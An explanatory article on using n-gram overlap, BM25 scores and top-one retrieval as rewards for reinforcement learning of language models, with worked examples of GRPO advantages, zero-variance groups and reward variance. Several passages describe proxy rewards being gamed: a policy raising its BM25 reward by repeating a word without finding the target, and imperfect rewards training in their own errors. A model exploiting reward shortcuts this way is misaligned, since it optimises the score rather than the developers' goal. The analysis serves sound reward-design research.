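# Dense and sparse rewards for text generation: n-gram overlap, BM25 scores and top-one retrieval as training signals

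## What are the rewards being compared, and what do "dense" and "sparse" mean?

In reinforcement learning, a system produces something, a program or a person gives it a score, called the reward, and a learning rule makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models use this method when they can judge a result but cannot easily write out the ideal answer, and the reward then serves as a proxy for what they want.

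A reward for text can be all or nothing, as when a search query earns it only if the right document comes up first. It can also be graded, as when a translation earns points for each phrase it shares with a human one. The choice affects how fast the model learns, what it ends up writing, and which shortcuts raise its reward. No known experiment compares phrase overlap, a search engine's matching score and first-place retrieval as rewards for the same model, so any comparison of the three has to draw on experiments that each cover part of the question.

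The basic set-up is the same in all of them. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token; the computer draws one, appends it, and repeats until the text y is complete. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole text, π(y | x). The field calls π the policy, and one complete text drawn from it a rollout. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to raise the expected reward:

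J(π) = E[ R(x, y) ], with x drawn from the training prompts and y from π(· | x)

R can be any program that takes a text and returns a number. It can be a search engine or a formula, because the learning rule uses only that number.

*DeepRetrieval* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with 3 billion parameters to rewrite search queries. The prompt contains a user's original query, the rollout contains some reasoning followed by a new query, and a search engine runs the new query. The reward adds a measure of retrieval success to a term for the correct output format. To keep training stable, a penalty is subtracted that grows as the policy drifts from the starting model. Training includes no examples of good queries, so the model learns to write them from a single number per rollout, and the results depend heavily on how that number varies with the query.

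### Two meanings of "dense", and a third from search

A reward can be called "dense" because it takes many values or because it arrives often. A graded reward takes many values, so a partly correct text gets some credit, whereas a binary reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A token-level reward gives a number at every token instead of the usual single number after the last token.

These properties vary independently. A BLEU score (a measure of phrase overlap, defined below) given at the end of a 300-token answer is graded, but it is one number for the whole answer. A checker that marked each token right or wrong as it appeared would be binary and token-level. From here on, "dense" alone means graded, "sparse" means binary, and rewards that arrive at every token are called "token-level".

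"Sparse" also suggests that success is rare, but how rare it is depends on the policy and the task as much as on the reward. Jiang and colleagues report that when Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model the same size as theirs but without their training, rewrote the queries, a passage containing the answer ranked first for 25.0% of the questions in Natural Questions and 44.4% of those in TriviaQA, two standard question sets. A binary reward for first place would therefore be positive quite often. On PubMed, the database of medical publications, the same model's queries found only 6.59% of the relevant papers within the first 3,000 results, so a reward for ranking one particular paper first would presumably almost never be positive at the start of training.

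"Dense" and "sparse" have a different meaning in search, where they describe how a retriever represents text. In sparse retrieval, a text becomes a list with one slot per word in the vocabulary, and nearly all the slots are zero. In dense retrieval, a neural network turns the text into an embedding, a much shorter list of numbers meant to capture its meaning (Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues, 2025, *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT*). A sparse retriever can supply a dense reward, as when Jiang and colleagues trained against BM25, a keyword formula, with a graded measure of ranking quality as the reward. A dense retriever can also supply a binary reward.

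### Rewards for overlap with a reference text

BLEU began as a way of scoring machine translation. It compares an output with one or more reference texts by counting n-grams, that is, sequences of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision p(n) is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. The count is clipped: an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference where it is most frequent, so writing "the" seven times gains little. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, who used BLEU directly as a reward, give the full score as

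BLEU = BP · exp( Σ w(n) · log p(n) )

where the weights w(n) are usually equal, which makes the second factor a geometric mean of the four precisions. BP is the brevity penalty. For an output of c words and a reference of r words, it is 1 if c is greater than r and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise. Precision alone would favour a very short output made of a few safe words, and BP is there to offset that.

BLEU takes a geometric mean of n-gram precisions, so a single zero precision makes the whole score zero. If the reference is "police killed the gunman" and the output is "police kill the gunman", three of four words match and one of three word pairs does, but no three-word sequence matches, so plain BLEU is 0. For short texts, a nominally graded reward can therefore be as flat as a binary one. Chang and colleagues avoided this by smoothing, which replaces the zero precisions with small positive values.

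ROUGE turns the fraction round. Lin, in *ROUGE*, proposed it for summaries, where the worry is more about missing content than about extra words:

ROUGE-N = (n-grams of the reference that the output also contains, clipped) / (all n-grams of the reference)

ROUGE-2 measures recall because it divides the number of matching word pairs by the number of pairs in the reference. Lin gave an example in which it scores two sentences equally even though they describe opposite events. The reference is "police killed the gunman", and the candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference, so both score 1/3.

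ROUGE-L instead finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest run of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the reference gives recall R, and dividing by the length of the output gives precision P. The two combine as

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) · R · P / (R + β² · P)

With β = 1 this is the ordinary F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A very large β leaves only recall, and Lin's package used this setting at the summarisation evaluations of the time. At β = 1 the first sentence scores 0.75 and the reversed one 0.5. Because ROUGE-L counts only one subsequence, "the gunman police killed" also scores 0.5, even though it keeps both halves of the reference intact.

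Shared words matter less if the trainer compares embeddings. An encoder network maps the output to a vector u and the reference to a vector v, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity between two text embeddings runs from −1 to 1. Two texts with no words in common can score high if the encoder has learned that they mean similar things, so the reward can only be as good as the encoder. BERTScore, which Chang and colleagues tested alongside BLEU, also compares embeddings, but of individual tokens in context.

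### BM25, and why it matters which side the model writes

BM25 scores how well a document matches a query, using nothing but word counts. Robertson, Walker and colleagues (1995), in *Okapi at TREC-3*, introduced it as a mixture of two earlier functions, of which one adjusted word counts fully for document length and the other left them alone. Many variants have followed. Lù (2024), in *BM25S*, sets out the one in Lucene, an open-source search library:

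score(Q, D) = Σ IDF(t) · TF(t, D) / [ TF(t, D) + k1 · (1 − b + b · |D| / L) ], summed over every word t in the query Q

IDF(t) = ln( 1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5) )

TF(t, D), the term frequency, is the number of times the word t occurs in document D. |D| is the document's length, L is the average document length in the collection, N is the number of documents, and n(t) is the number that contain the word. The inverse document frequency, IDF, makes rare words count for more. The classic formula lacks the 1 inside Lucene's logarithm, so it gives a negative weight to any word that occurs in more than half of the documents. This difference matters in small collections.

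The constant k1 controls saturation. With k1 = 1.2 and a document of average length, the fraction that multiplies IDF is 0.45 for one occurrence, 0.63 for two and 0.77 for four, and it never reaches 1. Forty mentions of volcanoes are therefore only slightly stronger evidence than ten that a document is about volcanoes. The constant b, between 0 and 1, sets how much length counts against a document. At b = 0.75, the fraction for one occurrence falls from 0.45 in a document of average length to 0.32 in one twice as long.

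All of this applies to D. The formula only sums over the query's words and doesn't use the query's length. So when the model being trained writes the query, adding a word can never lower the target's score in Lucene's version, and each repetition of a word adds its full contribution again.

The original BM25 did have a brake on repetition. It multiplied each distinct query word's weight by a further factor,

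(k3 + 1) · q / (k3 + q)

where q is the number of times the word occurs in the query. At k3 = 0 only presence counts; as k3 grows without limit the factor approaches q itself, the plain count. Robertson and colleagues set k3 to 8 for repeated words in some of their runs. Turnbull (2026), a search consultant, notes that engines now differ on this. Lucene counts a word that occurs twice in the query as 2, while Terrier, a research engine with k3 at 8, counts it as 1.8.

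Lucene's choice is sensible for queries typed by people. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues attribute it to the assumption that repetition in queries hardly matters, because keyword queries are short and seldom repeat a word. That assumption seems much weaker for a language model, which will write queries of whatever length and shape the reward favours. There is already some evidence from long queries written by people. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of long, reasoning-heavy questions, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues compared ordinary BM25 with a version that treats the query as a document, applying saturation and length adjustment to it. This version raised average ranking quality from 13.7 to 14.8 out of 100, but the gain mostly did not carry over to five other benchmarks.

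If the model writes the document and the query is fixed, the full BM25 formula applies to the generated text. Using a word four times instead of once in a passage of average length multiplies that word's contribution to the score by 1.7, and no amount of repetition can multiply it by more than 2.2 (at k1 = 1.2). Padding the passage also reduces the contribution of each match. If the model writes the query instead, using a word four times in Lucene multiplies its contribution by 4, and there is no upper limit. The incentives for writing documents and queries are therefore quite different, and an experiment on one is little guide to the other.

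Some details of the BM25 formula don't affect search rankings but matter when the score is used as a reward. Many versions, including the one in Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues' paper, multiply every word's contribution by k1 + 1. This keeps the results in the same order but more than doubles the reward. Lù points out that two variants, BM25L and BM25+, give a non-zero score even to a query word that a document lacks. The ranking doesn't change, because every document lacking the word gets the same constant, but a model rewarded by score could increase its reward by adding query words that match nothing.

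### Rewards from the result list

The remaining rewards discard the score and keep the order. Suppose the model writes a query y, the engine scores every document in the collection, and the target document lands at rank r, meaning that r − 1 documents score higher. Then

hit@1 = 1 if r = 1, and 0 otherwise

reciprocal rank = 1 / r

The first, the top-one retrieval reward, requires the target's score to exceed the best competitor's. A query can greatly raise the target's score and still receive no reward if it raises a competitor's score more.

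The most common graded measure of ranking is nDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain. It adds up the relevance of the first k results, with a discount for lower places, and divides by the best total that any ordering could achieve:

DCG@k = Σ rel(i) / log₂(i + 1), for places i = 1 to k

nDCG@k = DCG@k / (DCG@k of the ideal order)

Here rel(i) is the relevance of the document in place i, for example 1 or 0. With one relevant document, the formula reduces to 1 / log₂(r + 1) inside the first k places and 0 beyond them. First place scores 1, second 0.63, third 0.5 and tenth 0.29. Reciprocal rank falls faster, to 0.5 in second place, 0.33 in third and 0.1 in tenth. Both rewards are graded, but they change in steps. With one target and a cut-off of ten, nDCG can take only eleven values, and a query that improves the target's score without moving it past another document gets no extra reward.

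Papers also differ on what has to be found. In the question-answering experiments of Jiang and colleagues, a hit means that any passage containing the answer appears in the first N results, so several documents may qualify. For literature searches, they measure recall, the share of all relevant papers that appear in the first 3,000 results. Recall is graded when there are many relevant papers but binary when there is only one, so switching datasets can change the kind of reward without any change to the code.

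The rewards also make different demands on whoever sets up the training.

| Reward | Values | What the trainer needs |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE | Graded, 0 to 1 | One or more reference texts |
| Cosine similarity | Graded, −1 to 1 | A reference text or target document, and an encoder |
| BM25 score (Lucene version) | Graded, from 0 up; no ceiling when the model writes the query | A target document, and word statistics for a collection |
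| Reciprocal rank, nDCG | Graded in steps, 0 to 1 | Relevance labels for documents, and a search through all competitors |
| hit@1 | 0 or 1 | A target document, and a search through all competitors |

Searching through the competing documents takes time. In Lù's benchmarks, his fast implementation of BM25 handled 953 queries a second on SciFact, a small collection of scientific abstracts, but only 12 a second on MS MARCO, a collection of millions of web passages. At the slower rate, a batch of 1,000 rollouts would take over a minute to search unless the trainer ran searches in parallel. Computing the BM25 score of one known target doesn't require this search, and neither does computing BLEU, which compares the output only with its references.

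### Four queries scored by hand

A collection of three documents is enough to show the rewards pulling apart. Each document has eight words, so the length adjustment drops out.

- Target: "the volcano in the north erupted at dawn"
- Competitor: "the volcano in the south faces another volcano"
- Bystander: "the ferry in the harbour leaves at noon"

The policy's task is to write a query that finds the target. Four possible rollouts are:

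- a paraphrase, "lava burst from a northern peak before dawn";
- a generic query, "the volcano in the picture";
- a repetitive query, "volcano volcano volcano volcano";
- a discriminating query, "volcano erupted".

For ROUGE-1, the target document is the reference text. The generic query covers four of the target's eight words ("the" twice, "volcano" and "in"), so it scores 0.5. The repetitive query scores only 1/8 because clipping counts "volcano" just once.

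The BM25 scores in this example use Lucene's formula with k1 = 1.2. The calculation keeps common words and word endings, so "northern" does not match "north". A word that occurs in one of the three documents, such as "erupted" or "dawn", has an IDF of 0.981. "Volcano" occurs in two and has an IDF of 0.470, while "the" and "in" occur in all three and have an IDF of 0.134. The formula multiplies a word's IDF by 1/2.2 if the word occurs once in a document and by 2/3.2 if it occurs twice. So "erupted" adds 0.446 to the target's score and "volcano" adds 0.214. "Volcano" adds 0.294 to the competitor's score because it occurs there twice.

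| Query | ROUGE-1 | BM25 of target | BM25 of best other document | Rank of target | hit@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.125 | 0.446 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Generic | 0.500 | 0.441 | 0.521 | 2 | 0 |
| Repetitive | 0.125 | 0.855 | 1.175 | 2 | 0 |
| Discriminating | 0.250 | 0.659 | 0.294 | 1 | 1 |

The three rewards rank the queries differently. ROUGE-1 scores the generic query highest and BM25 scores the repetitive query highest, but neither query finds the target. hit@1 gives the paraphrase and the discriminating query the same reward, although the paraphrase succeeds because of one shared word and would fail if another document mentioned dawn more often. The paraphrase and the generic query have almost the same BM25 score, but only the paraphrase finds the target.

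The repetitive query shows most clearly that a target's score can rise without its rank improving. Each further "volcano" adds 0.214 to the target's score, so training on that score rewards the policy for repeating the word. But each repetition also adds 0.294 to the competitor's score, so the target falls another 0.080 behind.

The graded rank measures are less misleading here because both failing queries rank the target second, earning 0.5 in reciprocal rank or 0.63 in nDCG, while the successful queries earn 1. But second place among only three documents is a weak result, and neither measure distinguishes the generic query, which narrowly misses first place, from the repetitive one, which misses it by four times as much.

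Other overlap measures also score the discriminating query below the generic one. The F1 version of ROUGE-1 still ranks the generic query first, at 0.62 against 0.40 for the discriminating one. BLEU restricted to single words gives the discriminating query 0.05, the lowest score of the four, because the query has perfect precision but only two words, and BLEU penalizes brevity. This comparison is partly unfair to overlap measures, because a two-word query shouldn't be expected to resemble an eight-word document. A trainer could instead use a human-written query as the reference text. ROUGE and BLEU would then measure similarity to that query, which is a more reasonable target, but the scores would still contain no information about the competing documents.

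The BM25 ranking in the table also depends on k3, a search engine setting. At k3 = 8, the value Turnbull gives for Terrier, four repetitions count as 3, since 9 · 4 / (8 + 4) = 3. The repetitive query's score falls from 0.855 to 0.641 while the discriminating query's stays at 0.659, so the highest-scoring query is now one that finds the target.

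## How does the reward's shape change the policy gradient?

Before updating the policy, the learning rule converts rewards into positive or negative weights on the texts the policy has just written. Two rewards that look similar can produce very different weights.

### From reward to update

For a single prompt x, the expected reward is a sum over every text the policy could write:

J = Σ π(y | x) · R(y)

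Only π depends on the model's internal numbers. The gradient of J, meaning the direction in which to nudge those numbers so that J rises fastest, is therefore the sum of R(y) · ∇π(y | x). Nobody can compute this sum directly, because there are far too many possible texts. But the derivative of log π is ∇π / π, so ∇π equals π · ∇log π, and the sum turns into an average over texts drawn from the policy itself:

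∇J = E[ R(y) · ∇log π(y | x) ]

To estimate the policy gradient, a trainer samples a few rollouts and scores them. It multiplies each rollout's reward by ∇log π(y | x), the direction that makes that exact text more probable, then averages the results over the rollouts. The reward is only a multiplier, so the trainer doesn't have to differentiate it.

If rewards are never negative, this rule never pushes a sampled text down, and the estimate depends heavily on which texts happened to come up. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline b:

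∇J = E[ (R(y) − b) · ∇log π(y | x) ]

Subtracting b from the reward leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged. The probabilities of all possible texts sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0, and the term containing b averages to zero. This holds for any b that does not depend on the text being scored, and a well-chosen b gives the estimate much lower variance. The update makes a text more likely when its advantage, R(y) − b, is positive and less likely when it is negative.

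### How GRPO computes the advantage

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, takes its baseline from the rollouts themselves. For each prompt the policy writes a group of G texts, often 8 or 16, and rollout i gets the advantage

A(i) = ( R(i) − mean ) / std

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's G rewards. As Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, explains, the method otherwise follows an older algorithm, PPO, which trains a second network to predict the baseline. GRPO also limits how much one update can change a text's probability, and usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Neither feature affects how rewards become advantages.

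The division makes the units of the reward irrelevant. Multiplying every reward in a group by 2.2, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change the advantages. So the factor k1 + 1 in some versions of BM25 has no effect here, and a binary reward of 1 and −1 gives the same advantages as one of 1 and 0.

Suppose the four volcano queries scored earlier were one group. Their advantages would be:

| Query | Finds the target? | hit@1 | Reciprocal rank | BM25 of target | ROUGE-1 |
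|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Yes | +1.00 | +1.00 | −0.90 | −0.82 |
| Generic | No | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.93 | +1.63 |
| Repetitive | No | −1.00 | −1.00 | +1.49 | −0.82 |
| Discriminating | Yes | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.34 | 0.00 |

The paraphrase finds the target and has a positive BM25 score, but training on that score would make the paraphrase less likely because the score is below the group's average. Its probability would fall almost as fast as that of the generic query, which fails to find the target.

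Reciprocal rank is a graded reward, but it gives the same advantages as hit@1 here because any reward that takes only two values within a group becomes binary after the division. Partial credit for rank changes the update only if the group contains at least three different ranks, or if no rollout reaches first place.

### Binary rewards: the rarer outcome gets the larger weight

If a share p of the group succeeds, the mean of the binary rewards is p and their standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Putting these into the formula, as Mroueh does, gives

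advantage of a success = √( (1 − p) / p )

advantage of a failure = −√( p / (1 − p) )

With one success in eight samples, p is 0.125. The success gets an advantage of √7, or 2.65, and each failure gets −0.38, so the seven failures balance the one success. With seven successes, each success gets 0.38 and the single failure gets −2.65. GRPO therefore gives the most weight per sample to the rare outcome, which is a success on hard prompts and a failure on easy ones.

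Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, add up these weights to get the update for the whole group. If k of the G rollouts succeed, it is

σ · (average direction of the successes − average direction of the failures), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

The multiplier σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With a binary reward and a group of eight, it is 0.33 for one success, 0.50 for four, and 0 for none or eight. An even split therefore gives an update only about 1.5 times as strong as a single success does, so the weight varies little among groups that produce an update. The appendix of *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives the same scaling for the exact gradient, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of success.

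### Groups that produce no gradient

If all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator so that the computer doesn't divide zero by zero.) Now let p stand for the policy's underlying chance of success on the prompt, as opposed to the share in one group. The chance of such a zero-variance group under a binary reward is

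p^G + (1 − p)^G

since either all G rollouts succeed or all G fail. For G = 8:

| Chance of success p | All eight fail | All eight succeed | No gradient | Groups drawn per usable group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | under 0.1% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 12.9 |
| 0.9 | under 0.1% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 43.0% | under 0.1% | 43.0% | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | under 0.1% | 92.3% | 12.9 |

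The table is symmetric, so a group of eight successes contributes as little as a group of eight failures. It also takes as much compute to generate. All-success groups are less of a concern because the policy has little left to learn on those prompts, but they become more common as training succeeds. A run can therefore start with too many all-failure groups and end with too many all-success groups.

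Larger groups reduce the waste, but slowly when p is near 0 or 1. With 64 rollouts, the wasted share falls to 0.1% at p = 0.1 but is still 53% at p = 0.01. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt needs 11 rollouts at p = 0.5, and 69 at p = 0.05, to reach 95% of the update that a very large group would give on average.

An average success rate can understate how many groups are wasted. Jiang and colleagues' untrained query rewriter reached first place on 25.0% of the Natural Questions. If every question had a 25% chance of success, about 10% of groups of eight would be wasted. If the model always succeeded on a quarter of the questions and never on the rest, the average would be the same but every group would be wasted. Because the formula is convex in p, any spread in difficulty raises the waste above 10%. Bay and Yearick used actual solve rates for 215,608 problems in Big-Math, a collection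 of mathematics problems, to compute a waste of 44% at G = 8. Drawing groups directly from the logged rollouts gave a figure within two percentage points of that.

Graded rewards help the gradient mainly because they seldom produce exact ties, though some, such as unsmoothed BLEU and nDCG@10, can tie at zero.

### Measured cases of starvation

A severe case comes from medicine. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to answer questions about the heart. A judge model checked each answer against a list of criteria for that question, and the reward gave partial credit. They then computed the rewards that other functions would have given to 6,000 answers from training, six for each of 1,000 steps.

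A binary reward for a perfect answer would have gone to 21 of the 6,000 answers, or 0.35%. Some answers that earned about 90% of the available points would have received no reward. The 21 perfect answers could be in at most 21 groups, so at least 979 of the 1,000 steps would have had no reward gradient. The graded rewards that Ahmadi and colleagues proposed were above zero for 62.2% of the answers.

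Ahmadi and colleagues re-scored existing answers to find how rare the binary reward would have been. They trained no model on that reward, so we cannot tell from these numbers how a binary run would have turned out. A non-zero reward also does not guarantee a usable group, because the six rewards have to differ.

Partial credit alone doesn't explain Ahmadi and colleagues' training results either. On 500 held-out questions, their two graded rewards raised accuracy from 36.2% to 50.2% and 49.8%, while two graded rewards from earlier work reached only 39.6% and 41.2%. They attribute part of the gain to a bonus for questions with many criteria, which they expect to enlarge the gradient. Under the GRPO formula in their paper, it shouldn't, because the bonus multiplies all six rewards for a question by the same factor, and dividing by the standard deviation removes that factor. Their other reward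 has no such bonus and did about as well.

In mathematics the waste is smaller but still considerable. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Train Less, Learn More* that more than 35% of prompts produced no correct rollout when training models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They also compared two versions of GRPO at successive points in training. The relative test score tended to be lower when the share of all-failure prompts was higher, with a correlation of −0.86.

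That correlation is weak evidence that zero-variance groups harm training, because a better model fails on fewer prompts anyway and the correlation would appear even if those groups had no effect. Their intervention is more informative. It draws extra rollouts for all-failure prompts, two at a time, until one succeeds or the budget runs out, and discards surplus failures on other prompts. With the same rollout budget, training compute fell by about 48%, and test scores stayed level or improved slightly. But the method changes several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the reduction comes from finding successes on all-failure prompts.

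### Dynamic sampling, and what it costs

A trainer can keep the binary reward and change which prompts reach the update. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, does this with dynamic sampling. The policy writes 16 rollouts for each prompt. The program discards every prompt whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, and draws new prompts until the batch is full. The discarded groups would have added zero to the gradient, so the benefit comes entirely from their replacements, which keep the number of useful prompts constant when it would otherwise shrink.

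The team trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics and tested it on AIME 2024, a competition exam. Adding dynamic sampling raised the score from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of their five changes to plain GRPO. They added it last, so the gain might be different without the other four changes.

The discarded rollouts still use compute. If a share w of groups is useless, the program draws 1 / (1 − w) groups on average for each one it keeps. That is 1.8 at p = 0.1, 12.9 at p = 0.01, and at least 47 at the success rate in the medical data. The DAPO paper argues that the extra sampling need not slow training much, because a few very long answers usually determine how long generation takes. In its experiment, training reached a given score sooner with dynamic sampling than without it.

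*Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model with 1.5 billion parameters took 905 GPU-hours with DAPO and 528 with GRPO. Generating rollouts took 192 seconds per step with DAPO and 104 with GRPO. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 39.8% with DAPO and 37.9% with GRPO, though DAPO's other changes also contributed to that gain.

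Their own remedy is to predict in advance which prompts would waste compute. A small text classifier, trained alongside the policy, estimates the success rate from the prompt alone, and the program skips prompts with an estimate outside 0.2 to 0.8. This reached 39.4% using 530 GPU-hours, and 40.3% when combined with DAPO's other changes. With a 7-billion-parameter model on the same data, the gain over GRPO was only 0.3 points, apparently because most of the prompts were already suitably difficult.

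Another idea is to create the missing contrast by adding artificial failures to a group in which every sample succeeded. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) gives an example with eight real successes, where adding one artificial failure gives each success an advantage of 0.33 and adding eight gives 0.97. The paper concludes that the larger advantage does not improve performance. This is plausible, since the artificial failures contain no information about which of the eight successes was best.

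None of these methods can get a binary reward to work on a prompt where the policy never succeeds.

### Graded rewards: small differences become large ones

With a graded reward, the division by the standard deviation causes a different problem. Suppose the reward is a cosine similarity and there are two groups of four rollouts:

| Group | Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
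| Far apart | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.224 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| Nearly tied | 0.801, 0.802, 0.803, 0.804 | 0.0011 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |

A gap of 0.003 between the best and worst text produces the same advantages as a gap of 0.6. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, the better rollout gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, whatever the margin.

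This is a problem because a difference of 0.001 in cosine similarity between two sound paraphrases probably isn't meaningful. The appendix of *RAGEN-2* (2026) formalizes this concern. If rewards contain noise, the unavoidable error in a prompt's estimated gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards, so nearly tied groups get the noisiest updates.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this by removing the division. Removing it made the texts better and more varied when the reward came from a learned model, which gives graded, noisy scores. It had little effect when the reward was sparse and noise-free.

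BLEU and BM25 always give the same text the same score, so their errors, such as credit for sharing the word "the", are systematic rather than random. Systematic errors may well be worse, because they push the policy the same way every time, while random errors tend to cancel over many groups.

Binary rewards avoid the problem because their standard deviation within a group is either zero or not very small. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which studies models that recommend items, shows that at G = 8 the scaling factor for a 0/1 reward varies by at most a factor of 1.51. The paper also tests a graded reward, the share of human responders who named an item. If only one of 40 responders named an item and it is the only hit in its group, it gets the same advantage as it would if all 40 had named it. One run with the graded reward diverged after about 850 steps. Another, with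 a different model and a control on output length, trained normally and did as well as the binary version, so the paper treats the amplification as a worst case.

The small constant in the denominator partly limits the amplification of small reward differences. Mroueh writes the denominator as √(σ² + ε). With ε at 0.00001, a value he uses in one of his plots, the largest advantage in the nearly tied group falls from 1.34 to 0.45, while a binary group is practically unaffected. The choice of ε can therefore matter a good deal for a graded reward, though most users never look at it. Normalization also amplifies a small graded bonus added to a binary reward when every rollout fails, because the bonus is then the only difference between their rewards.

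### Removing the division

The simplest fix is to use R(i) − mean as the advantage without dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. The nearly tied rollouts then get advantages between −0.0015 and +0.0015, compared with −0.3 to +0.3 for the rollouts that are far apart, so tiny differences in reward produce only small updates.

But the units of the reward matter again. BM25 scores are higher for targets with many rare words, so prompts with such targets would tend to dominate a batch. The factor k1 + 1 would also change the weight of the reward relative to the penalty for drifting. A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation over the whole batch. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* reports that its graded reward kept improving under this scheme, although scaling by group worked better on a model with 2 billion parameters.

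For binary rewards, removing the division by the standard deviation makes advantages smaller and shifts weight away from groups where nearly all attempts succeed or fail. With one success in eight, the success gets 0.875 and each failure −0.125. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the reduction at nearly threefold for groups of eight and up to tenfold for groups of 64 to 128. A higher learning rate can't fully offset the reduction because it isn't uniform across groups. In Bay and Yearick's formula the multiplier σ becomes σ², so an evenly split group of eight gets 2.3 times the weight of a group with one success, up from 1.5 times.

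The division also changes what GRPO maximises, from the average success rate to, with large groups, the average of 2 · arcsin(√p), which is steepest when p is near 0 or 1. Raising a prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% then counts about four times as much as raising another's from 50% to 51%. On the Big-Math problems, Bay and Yearick find that the division increases the share of the gradient going to very hard and very easy prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%. They also ran a simulation without a language model, in which each of 6,000 artificial prompts was reduced to a single adjustable success rate. GRPO made progress on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled, but this only confirms the algebra.

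Dividing by the group's standard deviation is therefore easier to justify for binary rewards, where it gives more weight to hard prompts, than for graded rewards, where it can magnify trivial differences between rewards. With or without the division, a group whose rewards are all equal produces no gradient.

### Low reward variance means slow learning

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a general theory centred on the spread of rewards. It distinguishes a reward's accuracy from its variance. Accuracy is the share of text pairs that the reward ranks correctly. Reward variance is the variance of R(y) over texts drawn from the current policy, so it measures how widely the reward separates the texts that the policy is likely to write. A reward can be perfectly accurate and have almost no variance, for example if its cosine scores rank every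 text correctly but all lie between 0.801 and 0.804.

Their main theorem is a lower bound. The time that training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least of the order of

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

and this applies both to the reward used in training and to the true goal. A thousandfold drop in variance makes the bound ten times longer. The proof builds on an earlier result that low variance forces a small gradient in models that choose tokens through a softmax, as language models do. Razin and colleagues add that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the policy can't quickly move to a region where the gradient is larger.

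Two further theorems follow from this. First, training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks nearly every pair of texts in the wrong order, as long as the inaccurate reward scores a good text much higher than everything else. Second, which of two rewards works better can depend on the starting policy.

These results depend on fairly strong assumptions, including exact gradients and infinitesimally small training steps. The bound applies to ordinary language models, but the two further theorems apply only to "tabular" policies, which store a separate number for every possible output. The bound is also only a lower bound, so it does not show whether high variance makes learning fast.

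The theory can favor a binary reward over a graded one, even when success is rare. A binary reward has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 when success has a 1% chance. The nearly tied cosine scores have a variance of 0.00000125, about 8,000 times lower, so the binary reward is much better by this measure. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that gradients are exact. With eight rollouts per group, the binary rewards would all be the same in 92% of groups, and the policy would learn only from the remaining 8%.

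Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with a method that subtracts a baseline and does not divide by the standard deviation. They used a strong existing reward model as a stand-in for the true goal. They trained on this stand-in, on a compressed copy of it that kept every ranking but had a variance of only 0.111, and on five imperfect reward models with variances from 0.314 to 0.630.

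The compressed copy was perfectly accurate, but it raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the data, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the training reward and at 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own outputs correlated at −0.28 with the rise in the true reward. The exact coefficients mean little because there were so few reward functions and one was built to be accurate and slow, but the ordering of the runs supports the theory.

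In the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. But with longer training on an imperfect reward, the true reward levels off sooner and can fall. Variance speeds up learning of whatever the reward measures, including its errors. In a second set of experiments, with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate.

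All of these rewards were learned models of human preference. Razin and colleagues say their analysis extends to other rewards, but they did not train on a binary reward, BLEU or BM25.

They also considered multiplying all rewards by a constant c, which multiplies the variance by c². In preliminary tests this didn't change the pattern, and they warn that it amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient along with the signal. GRPO's division similarly rescales the rewards for each prompt, so it can enlarge a small difference between rollouts but can't make that difference more reliable.

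## Does a graded reward tell the model which words earned it?

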